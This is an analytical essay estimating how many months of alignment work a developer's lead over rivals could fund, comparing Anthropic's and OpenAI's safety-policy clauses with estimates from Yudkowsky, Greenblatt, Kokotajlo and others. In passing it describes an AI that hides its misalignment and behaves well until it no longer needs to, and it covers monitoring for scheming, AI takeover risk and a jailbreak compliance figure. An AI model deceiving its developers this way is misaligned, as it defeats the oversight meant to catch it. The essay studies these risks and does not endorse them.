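GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* explains why Anthropic changed its earlier policy, which had promised safeguards regardless of what others did. Anthropic argues that if it slowed down alone, less responsible developers could take the lead. The old rules also gave the company a reason not to declare that a model had reached a dangerous threshold, because that would trigger costly measures or a pause. The new clause could create a similar temptation, because a company that judges its lead to be small does not have to delay. As a partial safeguard, Anthropic must publish an analysis of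 its competitors if it uses their risks to justify going ahead when the industry's overall risk is high. If that argument plays a major part in the decision, Anthropic's board and the trust that oversees the company must also approve it.

The comparable clause in OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (April 2025) applies if another developer releases a system with dangerous capabilities but without comparable safeguards, and it doesn't mention a lead. In that case, OpenAI "could adjust accordingly the level of safeguards that we require in that capability area". It would first have to confirm the facts rigorously, find that the adjustment doesn't meaningfully increase the overall risk, and announce the adjustment publicly. Its safeguards would also have to remain more protective than the other developer's.

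This clause could apply to OpenAI when it is a year ahead, if a careless follower reaches the capability threshold, but would not apply when OpenAI is level with a rival whose safeguards are just as good. It also concerns how strict the safeguards are, not how long OpenAI should wait for them. The wording may change, since Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that OpenAI was rewriting the framework in August 2026. A new version could state how large a lead obliges the company to delay, and by how many months, which neither company's policy has done so far.

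## How much alignment work would the usual lead estimates pay for?

Suppose a developer is four months ahead of its nearest rival, which is about the lead Epoch AI found closed models had over open-weight ones in early 2026. To make its next model safer, the developer uses 24% more training compute, gives up 2 ECI points, diverts 20% of its staff and chips from research that would otherwise take a year, and halts work on the critical path for six weeks. Its rival does none of these things.

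The table converts each cost into months at a low value, a best guess and a high value (all calculated).

| Cost | Low | Best guess | High | Assumption that varies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 24% more training compute | 0.5 | 0.8 | 1.6 | Effective compute grows 300-fold, 30-fold or 5-fold a year |
| Loss of 2 ECI points | 1.0 | 1.7 | 2.1 | The frontier gains 8 points in 4, 6.9 or 8.5 months |
| 20% of research resources diverted | 0.8 | 3.0 | 3.0 | The exponent on resources is 0.3, 1 or 1 |
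| Six-week halt | 1.4 | 1.4 | 1.4 | None |
| Total | 3.7 | 6.9 | 8.1 | |

On the best-guess estimates, the developer ends up almost three months behind its rival. The package fits within four months only if the capability loss and the diversion are both at their low values and compute uses no more lead time than its best guess. Even the low value for compute is optimistic, because it assumes growth of 300-fold a year, which is a rate for followers catching up rather than for a leader.

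The exponent on resources, which sets how strongly research slows when it loses staff and chips, moves the total by 2.2 months, while the other two rates move it by a little over a month each. With the other costs at their best guesses, the total is 5.3 months at an exponent of 0.5 and 6.9 at an exponent of 1. If the true lead is six months, as it is under Epoch's stricter rule for catching up, the package fits at the lower exponent but not at the higher one. The compute and capability figures also tend to be wrong in the same direction, because both costs take longer to make up when AI progress is slow.

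It matters even more whether the diverted research was on the critical path. If the developer had to wait a year for new chips anyway, the slower research might not delay the next model at all. The best guess would then fall to 3.9 months, and the package would barely fit within the lead.

The total also depends on how long the diversion lasts. If the developer ends it after 12 calendar months, before the research is finished, the total is 6.3 months. If the rival also halts for six weeks, the original total of 6.9 months reduces the developer's lead by only 5.5 months. But a developer that needs to keep part of its lead in reserve has less than four months available for alignment work.

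### Counting a cost twice

The four costs can be added together only if they don't overlap. Suppose the developer measures the 2-point loss first and then buys the extra training compute to repair it. At thirtyfold growth, 24% more compute is worth 0.8 months of progress, or about 0.9 ECI points, so the finished model is 1.1 points worse. The extra compute and the remaining loss add up to 1.7 months, the same as the original loss. Adding the compute to the full 2-point loss would give 2.5 months, which counts 0.8 months twice.

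If the developer measures the 2-point loss on the finished model, after using the extra compute, then the extra compute and the loss both count, and 2.5 months is right. Fully repairing that loss would take about 63% more compute. Both the 2.5 months and the 63% are calculated figures. The developer therefore needs to record when it measured the loss as well as how large it was.

The same chips can also appear in two rows. A final training run can use much less compute than a developer's research, so a developer that has already set aside a fifth of its research chips for safety could use those chips for the extra training. Removing the compute row from the budget would then lower the best guess from 6.9 months to 6.1.

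### What people say alignment needs

The budget shows how much lead time the measures a developer has already chosen would use, but not whether they would be enough to align the system. Most estimates of how long aligning it would take are judgements rather than measurements.

In February 2017, Yudkowsky proposed one of the most precise estimates, that a careful project needs "at least 50% longer serial time" than one that cuts corners, "or two years longer, whichever is less". By this rule, a four-month lead would cover the minimum extra time if the project that cuts corners took up to eight months. If that project took two years, the careful one would need at least one extra year, and if it took four years or more, at least two extra years (calculated).

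The extra time depends on when the project starts and ends. If the project is a single new model that takes four months, the extra time is two months. If it is the whole path to automated AI research, the project is much longer. In July 2026, Kokotajlo's median date for full automation was the end of 2028, about 29 months away, and half of that is more than 14 months. Yudkowsky was writing about superintelligence, AI far more capable than people, so the single model is probably the wrong comparison.

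His case rests partly on how badly people predict how long projects will take. He recalls an experiment in which students gave much the same completion dates whether they were asked for the best case or the average case, and then usually finished slightly later than their worst-case estimate. He suspects that people who expect alignment to add little time are imagining that every step goes well. He also argues that his own list of precautions doesn't have to be right, because anyone with a concrete plan will have some list of precautions that take time. These arguments are a good reason to distrust an estimate of a few weeks, but they support the 50% figure much less strongly.

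*Brainstorm of things that could force an AI team to burn their lead* puts the required lead over less careful groups at more than a year. This is a lead in reaching artificial general intelligence (AGI), or AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people, and it includes ideas that the leading group has kept unpublished. The figure is this high because Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, both of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), expect developers to keep finding problems that force them to redesign or retrain large parts of the system.

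The list dates from July 2017 and describes a hypothetical company that could have a self-improving AI within a year if it ignored the danger. The company wants an alarm that goes off when the system thinks about something forbidden, but nobody can read the system's thoughts. Redesigning the system to be more transparent takes "a number of months". Separating its tangled parts by hand, or protecting it from people who try to trick it, takes "many months". Two such rebuilds of six months each would use up a one-year lead.

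These items can't be added up into a forecast, because they are alternatives, and the author warns that they are just the first ones that came to mind. The author also thinks the real, more basic difficulty is that developers might see clearly that their system has a goal of harming people but have no idea how to change it, in which case a few months of rebuilding wouldn't help. But today's reasoning models write out much of their thinking in ordinary language, so at least one listed problem is currently easier than the author expected.

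Greenblatt starts from how much time different levels of political will might provide. Plan A has strong international cooperation and ten years for safety work. In Plan B, the US government secures one to three years. In Plan C, a leading company uses a lead of two to nine months for safety work, then hands work over to AI systems quickly and somewhat untidily. Plan D has almost no lead, only a small team with limited compute inside a company. In Plan E, hardly anyone makes a serious effort.

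Greenblatt puts the risk of an AI takeover at 7% under Plan A and 75% under Plan E. The plans differ in how hard people try as well as in how much time they have, so the gap between these figures doesn't measure the value of ten years alone. A developer with ten years and no interest in safety might do no better than one with a few months. Greenblatt still thinks that most effort should go into Plans C and D. The hypothetical package would take 3.7 to 8.1 months, which covers most of the range of leads in his Plan C.

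### Burning the lead

The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, released on July 9, 2026 (Axios, *First look*, 2026), also includes a ten-year delay. In this scenario, the US and China agree to slow down, and superintelligence arrives in 2040 instead of 2030. The project recommends this agreement but doesn't predict it. Greenblatt is one of the six named authors, so the scenario isn't independent support for his figure.

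The scenario's alternatives include a Plan C called "burn the lead", in which US companies accept some regulation and slow down, but never so much that China overtakes them. In *AI 2027’s author returns with a plan to change the ending*, an 80,000 Hours interview recorded in late July 2026, Kokotajlo says this limits the slowdown to a few months. The alignment roadmap is written for a company in this position. It assumes a lead of 1 to 12 months, which its authors don't think is enough for a high degree of safety. They say a takeover by misaligned AI is arguably the most likely outcome.

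Kokotajlo thinks a few months is too little mainly because the worst failures may be hidden. After the Hugging Face hack, OpenAI could see what had gone wrong and change its safeguards. But a capable AI that knew it was misaligned might behave well until it no longer needed to, so its developer would have no failure to learn from. This is a strong argument against relying on quick fixes, and it also gives reason to doubt any estimate of the time needed, because a developer that can't detect the problem can't tell when it has solved it.

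He also expects delays to accumulate. Before superintelligence, developers may change their basic methods several times and train many models with each, and he thinks they will sometimes have to stop and start again with a different design. Three restarts of a three-month training run would take nine months (calculated). He also expects some safety measures to slow development throughout, and compares them to seat belts and airbags, which add to the cost of a car.

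Finally, he argues that hardly any deep problem takes only three months to solve. He thinks alignment will probably take more than a year, and isn't sure that a decade would be enough if people did all the research. He finds it plausible that a billion trustworthy AI researchers thinking at 100 times human speed would need a few years. Like Yudkowsky's 50%, these figures are judgements about an unfamiliar problem. The last one also assumes that the developer has already made the AI researchers trustworthy, which is a large part of the problem.

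Even ten years might not be enough. Kokotajlo cites a roughly 15% chance of total catastrophe if the world follows Plan A. That is about twice Greenblatt's 7%, though the two numbers may not cover the same outcomes. According to thezvi's *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A*, Soares doubts that the plan would work as written, because he thinks people who study alignment with the help of AI are likely to settle on wrong answers. He sees the plan as useful mainly because it might produce evidence that could persuade world leaders to shut down development completely.

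Others would use the extra time to improve people instead of AI. Yudkowsky has said that a few years won't be enough to solve alignment, and that he hopes for human intelligence enhancement. The roadmap considers whole brain emulation, running copies of human minds on computers so that they can keep up with AI. Its rough, low-confidence guess is that this would take three to five years with powerful AI and an enormous budget, which makes it almost hopeless for a company with a lead of a few months.

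All of these estimates come from people who think superintelligence could arrive soon and be very dangerous. Many of them also work together, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it might seem. Timothy B. Lee, one of the critics thezvi quotes, finds the scenario implausible because he doesn't believe superintelligence would be nearly all-powerful. A developer that agreed with him might need much less time than any of these estimates.

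### What a few months could still buy

A short delay can be useful even if it is too short to solve alignment. *What's the short timeline plan?*, a post by a member of Apollo Research, describes a company that expects to build AGI by 2027 but won't accept a delay of more than three months. At a minimum, the company must keep its models secure, since alignment work achieves little if someone steals the model and removes the safeguards. It must also make sure that the first AI to speed up research greatly, perhaps tenfold, isn't successfully scheming against it. If it meets both goals, it might use that AI to do safety research in less than a year that would take humans 100 years.

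Much of the proposed work can run alongside ordinary development. Thousands of simple probes could check a model's internal activity with almost no extra compute. A developer could also search 100 million real responses for signs of scheming, which the author describes as low effort. These measures need staff, but they don't require the company to stop training, so it could save most of its three-month lead for problems that do require a pause.

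The most expensive proposal is to keep models' reasoning readable. The author would accept twice the running cost for normal uses and five times the cost where the stakes are high. For the hypothetical developer that uses 40% of its compute to serve customers, doubling the compute for every request would cause a delay of 3.9 months, which is more than the developer will accept. Paying five times the cost on only the riskiest 1% of its traffic would cause a delay of about three days (calculated). The author notes that a company unwilling to pause for more than three months might also refuse to pay for readable reasoning.

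The company could also choose when to use its three months. Redwood Research has published a playbook for an imaginary developer that cares only about preventing a takeover. Until AI speeds up research about threefold, this developer focuses on building more capable models and uses its safety effort to prepare. It makes larger sacrifices later, when AI can do more of the safety work. If AI multiplied capability labour fifteenfold by then, a four-month pause might produce as much safety work as people could do in 7.5 to 20 months without AI, depending on how much human checking the work needs (calculated).

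Counted this way, four months could exceed the year of lead that MIRI asked for. Kokotajlo's objection still stands, though, because he already assumes help from expert AI systems when he says that three months is too little. The Apollo author doesn't claim that a short delay is enough either, and calls the post's suggestions nowhere near sufficient, comparing them to putting brakes in a car without even thinking about airbags. The case for using a small lead is that some precautions are much better than none. It is strongest if risk falls gradually with each precaution, and weakest if alignment depends on one discovery that might take years.

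### Anthropic's case for 12–24 months

Anthropic wants the US to have a 12–24 month lead over China by 2028. It thinks a close race would push companies in both countries to release models sooner, with less safety testing, and would make governments reluctant to regulate. It also thinks China would be more willing to cooperate on safety if the US were far ahead.

As evidence that it matters who leads, Anthropic notes that only three of 13 top Chinese labs had published any safety evaluation results as of last year. In a CAISI test with a common jailbreak, DeepSeek's R1-0528 complied with 94% of openly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the US models. These figures are about publishing and misuse, so they are weak evidence about whether any of the models is aligned. They do give a reason to care who leads, but they don't justify preferring a 12-month lead to a six-month one.

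Anthropic's target is the lead it thinks the US could get through tighter export controls and action against distillation, and isn't based on how much time alignment needs. Still, a lead of that size would match the shorter half of the range in Greenblatt's Plan B, and most of Anthropic's range would satisfy MIRI's call for more than a year.

A two-year US lead over China would not let one US company pause for two years, because a domestic rival would overtake it much sooner. US companies would have to slow down together to use that lead for safety. Kokotajlo now thinks the US should regulate its own companies first, which he expects to slow China too, and then invite China to do the same.

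The table shows how much alignment work each lead could cover. The ranges in months for the hypothetical package and its parts are calculated, while the figures for alignment as a whole are judgements. The table assumes that the developer can use its whole lead for alignment work and that its rival doesn't slow down.

| Lead | Example | What it could cover | What it probably couldn't cover |
|---|---|---|---|
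| 0–1.6 months | OpenAI over Anthropic, first half of 2026 | At the upper end, either 24% more training compute (0.5–1.6 months) or a six-week halt (1.4) | Both of these together (1.8–3.0) |
| 4 months | Closed over open-weight models | The extra compute, the 2-point loss and the halt together (2.8–5.1; best guess 3.9) | The full package with 20% of research diverted (3.7–8.1; best guess 6.9) |
| 7–9 months | US over China | The full package, though not at its highest cost if the lead is only 7 months | The more than a year that Kokotajlo and MIRI call for |
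| 12–24 months | Anthropic's target for the US over China | The full package, with 3.9–20.3 months to spare; Yudkowsky's extra time for a shortcut project of two years (12 months) or at least four (24 months) | Whole brain emulation (3–5 years) |
| 10 years | Greenblatt's Plan A and *AI 2040* | Repeated halts and restarts; a few years of alignment research by trustworthy AI systems | Possibly alignment research by people alone, which Kokotajlo thinks could take longer |
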